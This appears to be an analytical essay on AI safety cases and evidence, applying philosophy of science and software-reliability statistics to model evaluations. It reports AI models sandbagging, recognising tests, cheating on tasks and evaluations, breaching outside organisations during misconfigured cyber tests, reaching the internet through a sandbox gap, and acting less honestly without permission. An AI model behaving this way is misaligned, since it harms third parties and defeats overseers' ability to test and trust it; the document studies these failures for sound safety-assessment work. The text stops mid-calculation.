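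Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists. Penny builds a theory from the first part of a set of data and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie builds hers from the whole set. If we know both theories and can calculate their scores, it doesn't matter how the scientists built the theories. If they proposed the same theory, it is equally well supported in both cases. But if we can't see the theories, or don't know what methods the scientists used, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit the first part of the data. We have no such evidence about Annie, although she may have been just as careful.

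Penny kept the second part of her data out of the design and tuning of her theory, so it served as a held-out test. Such a test is especially useful when we can't judge a model's flexibility by counting its adjustable numbers. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses a machine learning result, described by Mikhail Belkin, that a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict new data well. This is surprising only if we expect simpler models to predict better. A researcher with held-out data doesn't have to rely on that expectation, because she can check how well the model predicts.

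But Penny can use the data in this way only once. If her theory fails on the second part and she revises it until it fits, she is in the same position as Annie and needs new data to show that the revised theory isn't overfitted.

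## Which claims in an AI safety case are central, and which are auxiliary?

A developer who argues from test results that an AI model is safe needs auxiliary hypotheses for the same reason Foucault did. The results show what the model did in a test, but the developer wants to conclude something about what it could or would do elsewhere. In a safety case, the developer has to write down the steps in between, which makes it easier to see what each result depends on.

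### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Safety cases come from industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power, and *Safety Cases* (2024) mentions six UK industries that use them. Many authors divide a case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, such as "the model cannot perform X harmful capability". The evidence might be a set of test results. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim and gives a reason to think the results bear on it. The top claim, for example that an aircraft's control system is acceptably safe, usually rests on smaller claims about components, procedures and operating conditions.

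*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with the most capable general-purpose models, adds objectives and scope. The objectives are what must be true for the system to be safe enough, and the scope is the range of conditions in which the case holds. If the scope covers only a model without internet access, the case gives no reason to trust the same model with access.

Every safety case also contains assumptions, some of which are simplifications that everyone knows to be false. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) call these "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. They want the people writing a safety case to show that each one is true enough for the decision at hand. Dorling's astronomer similarly assumed only that influences on the Earth's rotation were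 small.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can safely fly in the current wind. One defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. A defeater is a weakness in the argument that there won't be an accident, whereas engineers use fault trees to trace the events that could lead to one.

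Many defeaters are denials of auxiliary hypotheses. If a safety case lists them before a test, reviewers know which assumptions might later be blamed for a bad result, and its authors have less freedom to invent an excuse. Gohar and colleagues surveyed 46 papers and found that engineers mostly document defeaters in an ad hoc way. They propose a standard card that records who raised the defeater, which component and version of the system it affects, and what risk remains after someone has dealt with it. They also want to keep a record of the challenges that reviewers rejected, and cite John Rushby's argument that nobody can falsify a challenge that has no defined scope. "The tests may be unrealistic in some way" is a poor defeater, much as "some unseen matter near the Sun" was a poor defence of Newton's theory, because neither is specific enough to test.

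Traditional safety engineers are closer to Duhem's watchmaker than to his doctor. They design parts to precise specifications, and the same inputs produce the same outputs. Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and that its behaviour varies with the prompt. A company that builds a product on another company's model may find that the model has changed without notice.

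### How AI developers use safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent". Much of the early work consisted of sketches. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches for a hypothetical model whose developers could no longer rule out that it was able to cause a catastrophe.

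Companies had meanwhile adopted rules based on capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development. Such rules contain an implicit safety argument, since a developer that finds a model is below a threshold concludes that the model does not need the safeguards.

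OpenAI went further in September 2026, after several incidents with its own agents (AI models that carry out tasks using software tools). Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the model's later use inside or outside the company.

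Some of the guidelines address auxiliary hypotheses. OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds for blocking a run. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team should write a dissent looking for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must respond to it. The company should also be ready to pause every affected run if it finds a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, that might invalidate the case.

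The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks all this would put OpenAI far ahead of present practice, but doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that it relies on listing risks. This worry is reasonable and similar to Duhem's about crucial experiments, since a list of risks contains only those somebody has thought of.

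By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from training to internal use, or from internal use to public release. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend), it relies more on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Alignment becomes more important once the model has wider access.

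The central claim can therefore change while the model stays the same. Before a training run, the safety case might rest mainly on the claim that the model cannot escape its sandbox. By release, it rests more on the claim that the model follows its instructions, which mattered less while the model was sandboxed. The claim that the chlorine was pure changed its role in the same way when Prout's defenders began to ask a different question. OpenAI says that it uses several layers of protection to reduce its dependence on any single one. If the layers are independent and each is sufficient on its own, the conclusion can survive the loss of any one claim, and no single layer is central in the strict sense.

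### What a low score depends on

The simplest published pattern is the inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that developers could argue that a current system is not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, and Lee and colleagues describe a template by Goemans and others that does this for cyberattacks. The central claim is that the model cannot carry out a damaging attack. The prediction is that it will score low on tests of the skills involved. To get from the claim to a useful test, the developer needs at least four auxiliary hypotheses. (The labels "central" and "auxiliary" come from the philosophy of science and not from the template.)

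| Auxiliary hypothesis | How an able model could score low if it is false | Could its failure also explain a high score? |
|---|---|---|
| The tests resemble deployment | Real users give the model more time or better tools | Yes, if the test targets are easier than real ones |
| The tests drew out the model's full ability | The testers used poor prompts or too few attempts | No |
| The scoring is right | The scorer marks real successes as failures | Yes, if the scorer marks failures as successes |
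| The model does not behave differently when tested | The model underperforms on purpose | No |

The hypothesis about resemblance has already failed in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks and released to a limited group inside the company. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access. OpenAI points out that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A short test may leave out those opportunities even if each of its steps is realistic.

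Developers call drawing out a model's full ability *elicitation*. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, lists full elicitation among companies' stated intentions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An intention isn't evidence that the testers succeeded, and it is hard to show that nobody could have found a better prompt.

The last hypothesis is even harder to check. OpenAI reports on its alignment research blog that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A model might also *sandbag*, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. In its sketches, Anthropic imagines developers who cannot rule out that their model can do this strategically. They could test for this ability, but a model that has it could sandbag on that test too. A low score would then support the claim that the model cannot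 sandbag only if they already assumed that claim, much as the experimenter with two thermometers had to assume that temperature equals energy.

We can use probabilities to see how much the evidence from a low score depends on all four hypotheses together. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model can carry out the attack. If the auxiliary hypotheses are all true, a model that can carry out the attack has a 5% chance of scoring low. If any of them is false, we assume for simplicity that such a model always scores low. A model that cannot carry out the attack always scores low.

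If the reviewer is certain of the auxiliary hypotheses, a low score has a Bayes factor of 1 / 0.05 = 20 in favour of inability, and the probability of inability rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If instead she gives each of the four a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, they are all true with a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. Then:

P(low score | able) = 0.656 × 0.05 + 0.344 × 1 ≈ 0.377

The Bayes factor falls to about 2.7, and the probability of inability rises only to 0.73.

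Adding tests that rely on the same auxiliary hypotheses would help little. Even if a larger set of tests was certain to expose an able model whenever those hypotheses were true, the factor could not exceed 1 / 0.344, or about 2.9. But if she checked the auxiliary hypotheses and could raise the probability of each to 0.99, the original test would have a factor of about 11.

A high score is much harder to explain away, because poor prompts and sandbagging can hide an ability but can't create one. Suppose a scoring error gives a model without the ability a 2% chance of a high score. A model with the ability has a 62% chance, even with the less certain auxiliary hypotheses, so a high score multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 31. The same test can therefore provide strong evidence that a model is dangerous but only weak evidence that it is safe.

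This asymmetry holds only for claims about ability. Suppose the central claim is that a model *will not* break a rule, and it breaks one in a test. Its developers can reply that it recognised the test and treated the situation as fictional. For claims about what a model is inclined to do, a difference between test behaviour and ordinary behaviour can be a reason to discount a bad result as well as a good one.

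### One model, three measurements

In June 2026 METR estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

For example, suppose the model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 30 and cheats in 30. If the scorer counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40% and these tasks are beyond the model's 50% horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. If the scorer leaves out the cheating attempts, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. Under either of the last two rules, the tasks are within the horizon. When the success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a modest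 change in the rate can move the horizon a long way.

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not do the task honestly, although it may have cheated only because that was easier. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats more often on hard tasks.

Whether cheating should count as success depends on the central claim. If the claim is that the model can't do two weeks of research, a faked result is not a counterexample. But if the claim is that the model can't get round restrictions, cheating may demonstrate the ability that the claim denies. A faked result can also support the first claim while being evidence against a claim of alignment, that the model does its work in the way its developers intended.

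Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would need them on two of the three estimates but not on the lowest, even though all three come from the same attempts by the same model. A safety case that used only the lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, would depend as much on the scoring rule as on the model's behavior. More attempts scored by the same rule would not remove this dependence. The developer could learn more by closing the loopholes and giving the model the same tasks again, to see how many it can complete without them.

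METR did not consider these estimates robust, and it had said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Both higher figures are far above that limit. We shouldn't treat 270 hours as a finding about what the model can do, but the range is a good reason not to quote 11.3 hours alone.

### Breaches during misconfigured tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, which dated back to April. These tests relied on the assumption that the set-up kept the models from reaching real outside systems. They also bear on the claim that the models respect the limits of a task.

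The breaches are enough to show that the assumption about the set-up was false, since the models did reach outside systems. In Foucault's case physicists had to judge which premise to give up, but here nobody has to judge whether the isolation failed. We still don't know whether the claim about the models is also false. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real organisations, but not why they broke in.

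How strongly a breach counts against the claim that a model respects limits depends largely on what the model had reason to believe. In a cybersecurity evaluation, breaking into systems is often the assigned task. Suppose the instructions implied that every system within reach was part of the exercise. A model that respects limits might then commit the breach with probability 0.6, and one that doesn't with probability 0.8, so the breach has a Bayes factor of only about 1.3 against the claim. Now suppose there were clear signs that the system belonged to an outsider. If the two probabilities are then 0.02 and 0.6, the factor is 30.

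To tell these situations apart, investigators would start with the instructions and the records of what each model did and wrote as it worked. If a model wrote that a target seemed real but carried on, that would count heavily against it. If it wrote nothing about the target, the record would be harder to interpret, because a model may not write down everything that influences its actions. OpenAI says that models differ in how reliably monitors can detect mistakes from their reasoning and actions. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first industry-wide threshold for more powerful systems to focus on whether developers can monitor a model's behaviour reliably. An investigator who relies on transcripts has to assume, as an auxiliary hypothesis, that such monitoring is reliable for the model in question.

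Experiments could provide more independent evidence. Anthropic could rebuild the faulty environment with imitation targets and no outside connection, then vary one thing at a time. If a model stops when it sees clear signs that a target belongs to an outsider, the original confusion was probably important. If it continues, the misconfiguration does little to excuse its behavior. Running several models in the same environment would also help, but if all of them broke in, the cause could still be either the environment or a tendency they share from similar training.

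Anthropic's later precautions don't show whether it thought the main fault was more probably in the tests or in the models. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* quotes the company as saying that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The company also asked outside partners who test models with limited safeguards to adopt similar practices. These measures are sensible under either explanation.

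OpenAI had a similar incident on 20 September. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, a model in training used a gap in the network configuration to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Closing the gap would prevent a repeat by the same route, but it would provide no evidence about whether the model would use a different gap.

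OpenAI had better evidence against the model itself when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. In an interview that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had performed worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about its actions and more inclined to act without asking permission. If both models took the same tests, a general fault in the tests should have affected both, so the difference suggests a problem with the new model. Defending the new model would require a more specific explanation, such as that the tests were less believable to it than to its predecessor.

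Blaming the set-up can also weaken a developer's evidence of safety, which the developer may overlook. If testers were wrong about what their environment allowed a model to do, they may have misread other results from it, including the reassuring ones. A physicist can blame a faulty telescope and keep Newton's law because there is plenty of evidence for it from other instruments. The developer needs to work out how much evidence of safety remains without the results from the faulty environment.

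## What can be claimed after a failure has been found and fixed?

A developer who fixes a fault in a system usually has to decide how much of the earlier test record still counts. The calculation is simplest when no run has failed. Suppose the developer wants to claim that the system fails in fewer than one run in 1,000. A system with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 would have a 0.999ⁿ chance of completing *n* independent runs without a failure, which drops below 0.01 when *n* reaches 4,603. After 4,603 runs without a failure, the developer can therefore claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001, meaning that a system that missed this target would have had at most a 1% chance of passing.

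The claim depends on the auxiliary hypotheses that the runs are independent and that each kind of task turns up as often in the test as it will in real use.

Now suppose the system fails on run 3,000, and the developer finds the fault and fixes it. There are three obvious ways to go on:

- Assume that the fix was perfect and keep the earlier runs. The system then needs about 1,600 more runs without a failure.
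- Start again from zero, which takes another 4,603 runs.
- Count the failure as if nobody had fixed it. With one failure, the same claim takes 6,636 runs in all, so the system needs 3,636 more.

### What each count assumes

Counting the earlier runs as evidence for the repaired program is risky even if every fix is perfect. Suppose a program has 10,000 small faults, each of which causes a failure in one run in a million, so that the program fails about once in 100 runs. In 4,600 runs the developer sees about 46 failures and removes the fault behind each one without introducing new ones. If those runs count, the program has now passed, but it still has more than 9,950 faults and still fails about once in 100 runs, ten times the limit. The earlier runs could not have counted against the repaired program, because the developer would have removed any fault they revealed.

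Restarting the test count from zero after a repair looks much more cautious than continuing to count earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a case involving software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The electricity company had volunteered to show by testing that the software failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000, and had a simulator to produce realistic demands. The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, and would count only failure-free operation since the last repair. The regulator considered this conservative because it ignored all the earlier successes.

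It also ignores the earlier failure, which is evidence that the system is unreliable. If the software fails on its tenth run, the developers may have worked carelessly or the design may be too complicated, and there are probably more faults. Littlewood and Wright also point out that if a developer keeps repeating the test, the system will eventually pass, even if nobody fixes anything. A system with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 has a 1% chance of passing on each attempt. In ten attempts, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, and someone who hears only about the successful attempt will be far too confident in the system.

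Counting the failure as unfixed assumes that the system is as likely to fail after the fix as before. Littlewood and Wright defend this assumption, though it seems harsh on the developer, by pointing out that how much individual faults contribute to unreliability varies by several orders of magnitude and can be very small. Removing one fault may therefore make almost no difference.

The plan for when to stop matters here too. The 6,636 runs give 99% confidence if the developer planned to do that many from the start. A developer who would have stopped at 4,603 runs without a failure, and continues to 6,636 only after seeing one, has given the system two ways to pass. A system with a failure probability of 0.001 then has about a 1.6% chance of passing, not 1%. For a Bayesian, the posterior probability depends only on the numbers of runs and failures, so the stopping plan makes no difference.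 But a Bayesian has to count every run, including those that a developer who starts again from zero leaves out.

### Littlewood and Wright's stopping rules

Littlewood and Wright wanted a rule that would specify, after each failure, how many further runs without a failure the repaired system needs. They took the Bayesian approach, with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Their first rule counts failures as unfixed and requires a posterior probability of 99% that the failure probability is below 0.001. It requires 4,602 runs with no failures, 6,635 with one, 8,402 with two and 10,041 with three. (The first two figures are one lower than their classical counterparts.)

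Under this rule, the next test is as long as the first if the failure comes on run 2,033, longer if it comes earlier, and shorter if it comes later. After a failure on run 4,602, the system would need only 2,033 more runs, which seems lenient for software that has just failed.

They preferred a second rule, because a bound on the failure probability does not tell the reactor's operator how likely the software is to work for the next year. If we are 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.001, there is still a 1% chance that it is higher, and it could be much higher. So their second rule sets a requirement for the probability of getting through the next *m* runs without a failure. With a uniform prior and *n* runs without a failure so far, this probability is

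(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 4,602 runs without a failure, the probability that the next 46 will also be free of failures is 4,603 / 4,649, or about 99%. For the next 1,000 runs, it is about 82%.

If there has been one failure in the *n* runs, the formula becomes

[*n* / (*n* + *m*)] × [(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)]

The two fractions are nearly equal, so each has to be about 0.995 to give a product of 0.99. Reaching 0.995 takes about twice as many runs, 9,229 in all. Littlewood and Wright prove that under this rule each new test is longer than the one before, no matter how late the failure occurs.

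The table shows how many further runs without a failure each approach requires. The last column is based on requiring a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 runs.

| First failure on run | Keep earlier runs | Start again | Count failure as unfixed | Predict the next 46 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,503 | 4,602 | 6,535 | 9,129 |
| 1,000 | 3,603 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 3,000 | 1,603 | 4,602 | 3,635 | 6,229 |
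| 4,600 | 3 | 4,602 | 2,035 | 4,629 |

### Fixes that fail and fixes that do harm

A fix may fail to remove the fault, or it may introduce a new one. The first problem is less serious because the developer can repeat the run that failed and see whether the system now passes. A new fault could make the system worse without limit. Littlewood and Wright admit that their rules don't account for new faults, and that a model that did would have to be more conservative than theirs.

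Only runs since the fix can provide evidence about a fault that the fix introduced. The number needed depends on how much the developer trusts the fix. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the fix introduced a fault that causes a failure in one run in 1,000. The developer then needs about 1,650 runs without a failure to bring that chance down to 1%. This is far fewer than 4,603, but only because the developer was already 95% sure that the fix had not introduced such a fault. The best source for that figure is a record of how often similar fixes have introduced faults.

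A small doubt about a fix can matter more than a large amount of evidence about the old system. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an assessor who knows the old system's failure probability exactly and is confident to some degree that the new system is no worse. If the old system's failure probability is 0.001 and the assessor is 99% confident, the expected failure probability of the new system could be as high as

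1 − 0.999 × 0.99 ≈ 0.011

Nearly all of this comes from the 1% doubt, because the assessor has no evidence against the possibility that a bad replacement would fail every time. Even a few successful runs would make that extreme case very unlikely.

They also show that an assessor who is certain a fix improved a system can still be much too optimistic if they use the old system's prior for the new one. Suppose that, before testing, the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 runs. After 1,000 runs without a failure, its expected failure probability would be about 0.0000004, because a system that fails once in 100 runs would almost certainly have failed by then. Now suppose a fix makes any remaining fault ten times rarer, so the new system is either perfect or fails once in 1,000 runs. After 1,000 runs without a failure, its expected failure probability is about 0.0003,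 more than 600 times as high. The new system is certainly no worse than the old one, but its failures are so rare that 1,000 runs could easily miss them.

### Driving a changed car

Few assessors believe that a reactor's safety software is as likely to fail on most demands as on few, so a uniform prior, though convenient, rarely represents their beliefs. *Conservative Bayesian inference* lets an assessor state only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below some target. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the worst conclusion.

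*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Under a classical analysis, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality before an assessor can claim with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who starts with 10% confidence in this needs 476 million.

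With 90% prior confidence, one fatality raises the total given by their formula from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is this large because the assessor has not specified *how* safe a safe car would be. Under the worst prior, a safe car would hardly ever have had the accident, so the accident counts as strongly as possible against the car being safe. A company that wants to call the accident bad luck would have to drive more than 20 times as far to regain the same confidence.

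Zhao and colleagues also consider a change of software. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and the company replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no miles of its own to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million. This is more than A needed because the assessor had a separate reason to trust A's design, but the only reason to trust B is the comparison with A.

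When A's record becomes extremely long, further miles without a fatality can even *reduce* confidence in B. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, trace this to what the assessor left unspecified. An assessor who is 80% confident that B is no worse than A could also believe that B is worse precisely in the cases where A is excellent. Evidence that A is excellent then makes those cases more probable.

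They avoid this by asking for a stronger belief, that B is probably no worse than A *however safe A turns out to be*. An assessor can often justify this when the change only adds protection. If engineers leave a system as it was and add an independent monitor that can stop it, the new system fails only in situations where the old one would have failed too. More good experience with A then always strengthens the case for B. But in their worst case, before B has any runs of its own, confidence in B can never exceed confidence that the change did no harm. If the assessor is 95% sure of that, a billion perfect miles by A cannot make them more than 95% sure that B is safe enough.

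The assessor can therefore use the old evidence only with the auxiliary hypothesis that the fix did no harm. Some engineers don't allow this assumption. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tested software to be the same version as the software in the reliability claim. Retesting each version is safe but expensive for a product that changes every few weeks. A compromise is to release the new version in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a proposal in which limited early use keeps the risk small while evidence from safe operation accumulates.

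### Where the models strain for AI

These methods come from reactors and vehicles, and applying them to general-purpose AI models is an inference. Their assumptions are harder to defend there, starting with the assumption that test runs are independent. Suppose a developer tests a model on 4,600 prompts, made up of 100 small variations on each of 46 ideas. If the model always reacts the same way to variations on one idea, the test amounts to only 46 runs. If none of them fails, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.095, not the 0.001 that 4,600 independent runs would give. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show how assessors can account for doubts about independence by treating the chance that one failure follows another as a further unknown.

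The way a model is used can also change. Suppose a model fails on half of all requests of a certain kind, and on nothing else. If such requests make up 0.1% of the test, the failure probability is 0.0005, and the model meets the target. If users later find the model useful for such requests, and they become 5% of its work, the failure probability rises to 0.025 without any change to the model.

Attackers make this worse because they look for requests that make the model fail. A model that gives a harmful answer to one random attempt in 10,000 easily meets a limit of one in 1,000. But an attacker who automates 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the prompt that worked. Fixing the model's response to that prompt gives attackers a reason to try others, which changes the mix of requests the model receives. Tests run before the fix then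 no longer represent that mix, even if they once did.

What can be claimed also depends on the type of fix. A filter that blocks harmful answers from an otherwise unchanged model resembles the added safety monitor. If the model only answers questions, the filtered version can give harmful answers only where the old one did. The argument is weaker for an agent, which may find another route when an action is blocked. There is no such guarantee after retraining, which can change the model's behaviour on any request. Zhao and colleagues treat a thoroughly retrained component as a significant new version even in a car. The developer therefore needs direct evidence that the retrained model is no worse, and much of it must come from new tests.

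### How a test set wears out

New tests take a lot of resources to create, so developers are tempted to reuse old ones. Once developers have used a test set to guide a revision, it is no longer held out, and statisticians have worked out how repeated reuse makes its results less reliable.

Suppose a developer wants a filter to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and tests 100 filters on the same 1,000 prompts, half of each kind. If all the filters classify prompts at random, each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best will score about 54% by luck. This is the usual effect of selecting the highest score from many, and a statistician can correct for it by accounting for the number of filters tested.

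The developer can get a higher test score by reversing the answers of every filter that scored below 50%, then having all 100 filters vote on each prompt. The combined filter will score about 60% on the test set, but its accuracy on new prompts is still 50%. Its test score is higher because the developer built it using the earlier scores, each of which gave a little information about the right answers. The usual correction for 100 comparisons doesn't cover this, because it assumes that the developer chose every filter without looking at the test set.

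One remedy is to limit what the developer learns from each test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a "reusable holdout", in which analysts can use the training data freely but can check their ideas against the held-out data only through an algorithm. Analysts overfit less when the algorithm reveals less. The protection is still finite because, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set.

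Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how often a self-improving system adopted changes that brought no real improvement. A language model proposed up to eight changes at a time to a program that classifies land by its type of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, the system adopted the change that scored best on a fixed test set, if it beat the current version. The researchers then checked every adopted change on 50,000 examples that the system had not used. With a test set of 2,000 examples, 75 of about 390 adopted changes, or 19%, were not real improvements. A test set five times as large reduced this only to about 17%.

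The proposed method shows the language model only whether the system adopted a change, not the scores. It counts the sequences of decisions that could have led to the current round and requires stronger evidence as their number grows. By the tenth round, with two changes adopted and eight candidates each time, there are 36 × 8² = 2,304 such sequences. In 30 runs with each size of test set, this method adopted no change that failed the check, and the final program was about as good as the best from the other methods.

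The experiment is also a reason not to exaggerate the danger. Under the simple rule of adopting the best score, the program's real accuracy improved by about 7 percentage points, and the smaller test set overstated the gain by less than half a point. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reuse in practice often causes less overfitting than the worst case in theory. But forest classification is judged by average accuracy. If a safety claim concerns failures that should happen less than once in 1,000 runs, an error of half a percentage point is five times the allowed failure rate.

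After an AI model fails a test, its developers usually read the transcript, work out what went wrong, and may train the model on similar examples. They have to examine the failure to find its cause, but afterwards a pass on that test, and probably on others like it, is no longer independent evidence that the fix worked. They can use some tests for diagnosis and keep others sealed, but a sealed test becomes a diagnostic one as soon as they open it to find out why the model failed.

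## What have later tests of fixes to AI models shown?

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce known faults in other models. They kept their sealed tests separate from the tests that guided the repair. They chose ten widely studied faults, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, complying with disguised harmful requests, and reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing what the user wanted). The models being repaired were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion adjustable numbers.

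For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the faulty model with it for about half an hour, and saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The agents never saw the questions, but they used the scores to guide their next attempts. The researchers also withheld one more benchmark for each fault and didn't mention it in the agents' instructions.

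They measured each repair by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed:

(score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined three benchmarks by multiplying the three fractions and taking the cube root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it a third. This makes it hard for an agent to win by repairing only one form of the fault.

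### What the held-out tests supported

For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the training had done nothing and each comparison were a coin flip, the probability of ten wins would have been 1 in 1,024. So the repairs were not just overfitted to the benchmarks that guided them. But the number of wins doesn't measure the size of the effect. On sycophancy, the agents closed only 23.3% of the gap in one run and 29.4% in another. Such a result can support a safety case that needs a model to be *less* sycophantic, but it gives little support to one that needs the model not to be sycophantic.

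The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer a fully independent check on the method they chose. They also tested the repaired models with Petri, an auditing tool that runs conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody had used Petri's results to select these methods. In the Petri tests, the repaired models did better than the originals for almost every fault, whether the conversation lasted one, three or five turns.

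Chen and colleagues also used the same methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the gains persisted. This supports a claim about the training methods, but test results from one repaired model don't carry over to another, because each larger model was trained separately and could have developed its own faults.

Varied tests mattered here, as they did for Kepler. Repairs that the agents tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise, and even several benchmarks left room for error. In a further experiment, the researchers accepted only methods that another AI model judged novel. These did at least as well as the usual methods on the tuning benchmarks, but in the Petri audit the novel fix for power seeking did much better and the one for sycophancy did worse. The benchmark scores alone gave no reason to expect this difference.

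The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the flagged methods were included in the reported results. But the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and the researchers warn that an agent more intent on reward could manipulate the evaluation.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version it produced scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults, against 72% for the released model. This is weaker evidence of a repair than it seems, because the agent had used the audit to guide its work, which it had not done with the small models.

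All these tests measured the ten faults, not whether a model is aligned. Repairing one fault can worsen another, so in the final experiment the researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten. They also rejected methods that made the model recognise tests more often or refuse more harmless requests, but faults outside the list could still have worsened unnoticed. The researchers didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a related danger. Alignment research that is hard for people to check may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, leaving the developer confident in a model that isn't aligned. Public benchmarks reduce this danger for faults that people already know how to measure.

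### Did the model change, or did it recognise the test?

A better score after a fix can mean that the model behaves better, or that it has become better at noticing when somebody is testing it. Suppose a model breaks rules in 20% of tests that it takes for real work, but in only 2% of those that it recognises as tests. Before the fix it recognises 30% of them:

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% = 14.6%

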